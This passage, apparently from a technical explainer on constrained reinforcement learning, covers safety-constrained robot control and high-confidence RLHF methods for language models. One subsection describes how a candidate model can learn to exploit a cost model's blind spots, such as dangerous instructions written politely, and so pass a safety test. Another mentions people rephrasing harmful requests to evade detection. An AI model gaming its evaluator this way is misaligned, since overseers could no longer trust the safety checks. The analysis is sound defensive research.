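Vignola and colleagues then used neural networks to control a race car, again at 60 decisions per second. The car's measurements arrive late, so the agent used the last five, 45 numbers in total. It learned first from recorded drives and then on the car itself. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a limit above zero would allow several light bumps or one harder crash. In three runs, the agent earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs.

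### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues train their policies in simulation, so the robot doesn't have to explore. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, estimates how a change ξ in the policy's parameters would affect the reward and the constraint. It then chooses the change closest to the one that would improve the reward fastest, subject to

$$\alpha V_1+\nabla V_1\cdot\xi+\frac{b}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0,$$

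where V₁ is the expected cost minus the budget, and α and b are positive settings. If the policy is below its budget, V₁ is negative and the update may use part of the slack. If the policy is over budget, the predicted cost has to fall. The last term discourages large updates, for which a straight-line prediction of the cost would be unreliable.

The theorem allows V₁ to measure how far either an average cost or the probability of an unsafe episode exceeds a limit. It also allows biased estimates, which most practical algorithms produce. If the initial policy is safe, V₁ stays below an error margin that depends on the bias and the number of simulated episodes. Meeting the constraint exactly would require lowering the limit by that margin.

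Estimating the gradient reliably can take a great deal of simulation. The formula requires about 460 million episodes per update for a policy with 100,000 parameters, assuming gradient estimates of at most 1 per parameter, a sampling error of 0.1 and a total failure probability of 5% over 1,000 updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the formula's requirement or the theorem's limit on step sizes.

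They also used an average cost in the experiments, because learning tended to stall when the signal recorded only whether the whole episode was safe. Without discounting, a suitable choice of this cost keeps the probability of an unsafe episode at or below δ, by the union bound. Discounting weakens this guarantee, but they found it worked better in practice. With 500-step episodes and γ = 0.99, a nominal limit of 1% would guarantee only that at most 30% of episodes are unsafe.

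The humanoid was a Unitree G1, which had to walk, squat and crawl. The walking constraint required the robot to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure between its points of contact with the ground. Mestres and colleagues varied friction, sensor errors and outside pushes during training, then transferred the policies to the robot without further learning.

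In simulation, RSGF-RL had far fewer unsafe walking episodes than ordinary PPO and eventually reached a similar reward. On the squatting task, it was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it got more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks.

The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. Mestres and colleagues penalized PPO for unsafe flying, but PPO still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. RSGF-RL kept the rate of unsafe episodes low throughout training in simulation, with little tuning. On the real drone, its policy avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

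## Testing a language model for harm before release: high-confidence RLHF

A language model that answers a single question poses a simpler problem than the robots in the last section, which had to predict how each action would change their situation. The prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the only action, and then the episode ends, so there are no transitions to learn and no later rewards to discount. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes a multi-step version in which each token (a word or part of a word) is an action and the text so far is the state.

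The difficulty lies in the reward and the cost, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns these scores from people's judgements. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a neural network called the reward model learns a score r that predicts their choices:

$$\Pr(y^+\text{ preferred to }y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}.$$

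This is the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring of two responses 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1 point, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Without that penalty, training can keep raising the score while the answers get worse.

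### Helpfulness as the reward and harm as the cost

A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime is helpful and harmful at once, so a single score has to mix the two. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Their raters ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harm, and labelled each response safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. The harm judgements train a cost model C, and the problem becomes a one-step CMDP:

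$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d.$$

The averages are over prompts and the model's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Safe RLHF solves this problem with a Lagrange multiplier that it adjusts during training.

Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small language model, through three rounds of training, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the final model more helpful. Seven fixed weights on the cost all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and safety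 than the adjustable multiplier.

These are large improvements, but Safe RLHF does not bound the probability of returning a model that exceeds the cost budget. Training relies on noisy estimates of the average cost, and nothing in the algorithm prevents this failure.

### Training with a margin and testing on new prompts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian pattern to prompts. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate to maximise reward while keeping its average cost, plus a margin, within the budget. The candidate then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost. If the bound exceeds the budget, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of the candidate.

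The test doesn't need importance sampling. The cart-pole algorithm had to evaluate a candidate using another policy's episodes because running an unsafe candidate could do damage. A language model can answer test prompts without anyone acting on the answers, so every answer comes from the candidate itself and gets equal weight. Testing would be less safe for a model that can use tools, since its test answers could have real effects.

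Suppose the budget is 0 and a candidate's answers have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how often a model would pass if these were its true average and standard deviation.

| Test prompts | 95% upper bound | Decision | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.002 | No solution found | 47% |
| 4,000 | −0.024 | Release | 94% |

The candidate is equally safe in both rows, but 1,000 prompts are slightly too few to show it. About 1,080 would be enough if the estimates stayed the same. At δ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the bound for 1,000 prompts would be −0.009 and the candidate would pass.

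The t-test's normality assumption is much more plausible for thousands of equally weighted answers than for importance-weighted episodes. If the test used Hoeffding's inequality instead, with costs between −5 and 5, it would take about 60,000 prompts to approve the same candidate.

The margin used in training is K times the standard deviation of the cost, where

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n},$$

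B is the number of responses in a training batch and n is the number of test prompts. Training evaluates many versions of the model on the same prompts, so its cost estimates tend to be too low, and the margin compensates for this. With B = 128 (32 responses on each of four processors), n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.50. The final test requires a margin of 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that meets the training constraint on new prompts should pass easily.

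The printed algorithm has an error for budgets other than zero. It compares the upper bound on the raw cost with 0 instead of the budget d, so with d = −4 it would approve a model whose average cost is clearly −1. Subtracting d from every cost before the test fixes this.

The theorem also counts "no solution found" as safe by definition. That is reasonable if the operator then releases nothing, but an operator who goes back to an older model has no guarantee about that model. As in Daedalus, δ applies to a single test, not to a series of tests on retrained candidates.

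### Results on three small models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with the reference model, which was trained only on example answers. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF used the same reward and cost models, trained on the preference data from *BeaverTails* (2023).

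The cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe on all three base models. Among prompts that both methods answered safely, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher 70.21% of the time for Llama and 92.2% for Qwen2.5. Training optimised both scores, so a separate judge provides better evidence. The table shows verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, another language model, in percent. The overall verdicts use prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, and the others use 100 random test prompts.

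| Base model | Criterion | HC-RLHF beats Safe RLHF | Tie | Safe RLHF beats HC-RLHF | HC-RLHF beats reference | Safe RLHF beats reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Overall | 28 | 55 | 17 | 72 | 63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 | 87 | 76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 | 85 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35 | 45 | 20 | 80 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 | 87 | 73 |
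| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 | 81 | 61 |

HC-RLHF did better in every comparison, but the evidence that it is more helpful is stronger than the evidence that it is safer. If the two methods were equally good, helpfulness gaps this large would occur less than 1% of the time, while the harmlessness gaps would occur about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen2.5. These figures don't account for differences between training runs, because the judge compared only one model from each method.

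The gain in helpfulness is odd, because a stricter constraint can't raise the highest achievable reward. The training method may explain it, since HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, whereas the original Safe RLHF used PPO. If the baseline kept PPO, the comparison mixes the effect of the constraint with that of the optimiser.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples, with a budget of 0 and δ = 0.1. They then measured each model's cost on a large held-out dataset, and none exceeded the budget. This result puts the true failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows.

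However, every candidate was safe and passed the safety test, so the algorithm would have had the same safety record without the test. The trials show that training with a margin produced safe models, by the cost model's standard. A better experiment would test candidates with costs slightly above the budget and count how many wrongly pass.

A second experiment lowered the budget in steps, using Llama-3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test prompts:

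| Budget | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF within budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran only one trial per budget, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate. The result again supports using a margin, and Safe RLHF might do as well if its target were set slightly below the budget it has to meet.

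### What a cost of zero means

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same number to the cost of every response to a prompt therefore leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged, even if the number differs between prompts. This means comparisons alone can't determine which responses have a cost above zero. In the example with 4,000 prompts, adding 0.03 to every cost would raise the upper bound from −0.024 to +0.006 and reverse the decision, although the new cost model would fit the raters' comparisons equally well.

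Safe RLHF uses the safety labels to fix this. For a pair in which y_w is more harmful than y_l, with labels s of +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, the cost model minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The last two terms push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Their first cost model classified 95.62% of test responses correctly, and the later ones about 85%.

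HC-RLHF drops the label terms, on the grounds that they artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. It still treats a cost above zero as harmful, but nothing in its training data gives zero that meaning. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also trained a cost model with the Bradley–Terry objective. The reference model's average cost was about 0, and 55% of its responses counted as safe. If the same holds for HC-RLHF, a budget of zero would mean roughly "no more harmful on average than the reference model", which is a much weaker standard than "harmless".

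A test could use that standard explicitly by having the candidate and the reference model answer each test prompt, then putting an upper bound on the average difference in cost. Adding the same number to all costs for a prompt doesn't change the difference, so comparisons are enough to define it. This would be a no-worse guarantee, like the one for the cart-pole.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons overwhelm the labels, because five responses to a prompt have ten comparisons but only five labels. They say a safe response could then get a positive cost just for being slightly worse than other safe ones. But the loss above includes two label terms with every comparison. Suppose the scores could vary freely and raters never ranked a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. For the highest-scoring safe response, each comparison would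 push its cost up with a gradient of at most one half, while the accompanying label would push it down with a gradient above one half once the cost became positive. The loss would therefore keep the cost of every safe response at or below zero.

Their examples of real mistakes are more convincing. One response tells a novelist that picking a lock requires a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Raters would call it safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model gave it a cost of 0.80, apparently because of its vocabulary. Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. This classifier agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain classifier as the source of the cost, but it reduced harm much less than their combined model.

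"Certifiable" in the title refers to optimisation. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough fixed penalty keeps the best solution close to the budget, but they don't bound the probability that a trained model exceeds it.

### Harmful answers within a safe average

Dai and colleagues first required every response to satisfy their constraint, then relaxed this to a constraint on the average because the stricter version is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many later methods use the same relaxation.

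A limit on average cost is especially weak here because learned costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 15. The average is −0.20, and with 4,000 test prompts the 95% upper bound is about −0.11. So the model passes with a budget of 0, even though one answer in 20 is seriously harmful. The first section used Markov's inequality to limit the frequency of disasters, but it doesn't apply to costs that can be negative.

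A simple alternative is to score each answer 1 if its cost is above zero and 0 otherwise, then test the share of harmful answers. If 40 of 4,000 answers score 1, the model's true share is at most 1.3% with 95% confidence. This bound comes from the binomial distribution, so it doesn't need the normal approximation.

*Safety by Design* (2026) limits the cost that actually occurs, in problems where the agent makes one decision per round. Its δ is the tolerated probability that a single decision is unsafe because of random variation in its cost. In HC-RLHF, δ = 0.1 applies to the whole model and does not specify what share of its answers may be harmful.

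Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues instead constrain the distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, ranks the costs of the new model and the reference model from lowest to highest and compares them at each rank. The average reduction across all ranks must reach a set amount (10 in the experiments), with any increase counted as zero. A model that cut costs by 12 at the lowest 90% of ranks would therefore meet the requirement even if its worst 10% of answers were more harmful than the reference model's. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that risk is guaranteed to fall only if such increases vanish, and report that they typically do as training proceeds. Users can also give the highest costs more weight.

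The RAD paper compares seven weightings of RAD with Safe RLHF, using Qwen2.5-3B. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. For RAD, the figure was 97% when it counted only the highest costs, 92% with equal weights, and 88% when it focused on a single rank. RAD therefore improved safety with most weightings, although the paper claims it did so with all of them. RAD has no safety test or failure probability, and the comparison leaves out HC-RLHF.

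### Errors in the learned cost

HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to train the candidate and to test it. If that model gives a low cost to dangerous instructions written in a polite tone, the candidate may learn to write in that tone and will then pass the test. Testing on new prompts protects against lucky samples, but it can't reveal a mistake that the cost model makes on every prompt.

The cost model may also be less accurate on the candidate's answers than on ordinary test data, because training favors answers that the cost model scores well. A second cost model, trained on separate data, would catch some of the first one's errors. Human raters would be a more direct check. If they examined 1,000 of the candidate's answers and found none harmful, the true share of harmful answers would be at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, as long as the raters were reliable.

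Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025), in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, aim for a guarantee about the true reward rather than a learned one. Their algorithm, POSTPI, starts from a dataset of preferences and an initial policy chosen by the user. It has at most a δ probability of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true, unobserved reward. Because the guarantee compares two policies, the reward scale doesn't need a meaningful zero. They tested POSTPI on simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium, so its performance on language models is still unknown.

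### When the prompts change

The HC-RLHF theorem assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when language changes or when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

Suppose 5% of the test prompts ask for something dangerous, and the model's average cost is +2 on those and −0.5 on the rest. The overall average is −0.375, well within a budget of 0, so the model passes. If dangerous requests rise to 20% of all prompts, the same model's average reaches 0, and any further rise puts it over budget. For a user who sends only dangerous requests, the average cost is +2.

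Splitting the prompts into k groups by kind and testing each group separately would help. If each test has a failure probability of δ/k, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that passes every test stays within its budget for any mixture of the groups. The model in the example would fail the test on dangerous requests. Separate tests protect against changes in how common each group is, but not against new phrasing within a group.

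There is some experimental evidence about unfamiliar prompts, but no guarantee. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested their models on prompts from HarmBench, which are designed to provoke harmful answers and weren't used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated Safe RLHF less harmful than the reference model on 68% of prompts and more harmful on 12%. A version of RAD that gives exponentially increasing weight to high costs was rated less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% and more harmful on 20%, while the equal-weight version was rated less harmful on 38% and more harmful on 40%. Giving more weight to the worst answers may therefore help with new prompts, but the differences are modest.

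A change in prompts may also call for a different balance between helpfulness and harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, adjust this balance without retraining the language model. For a fixed multiplier λ, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

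In the fast-and-slow example, the right multiplier made every mixture of the two actions equally good. Here, the penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the best policy unique for each λ. That policy's average cost never rises as λ increases, so the method LARA can find the right λ by binary search on a small set of prompts. The language model then writes several responses to each prompt, and LARA picks the one with the highest r − λC.

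Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues say that λ corresponds to the constrained optimum when LARA chooses among complete responses. This holds exactly for the policy in the formula, but always picking the highest-scoring response only approximates that policy, so the average cost may differ from the budget. They also warn that λ may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from users' prompts. An operator could recalibrate λ on recent prompts with far less compute than retraining the model would take, but would still need a safety test on other recent prompts to get a guarantee like HC-RLHF's.
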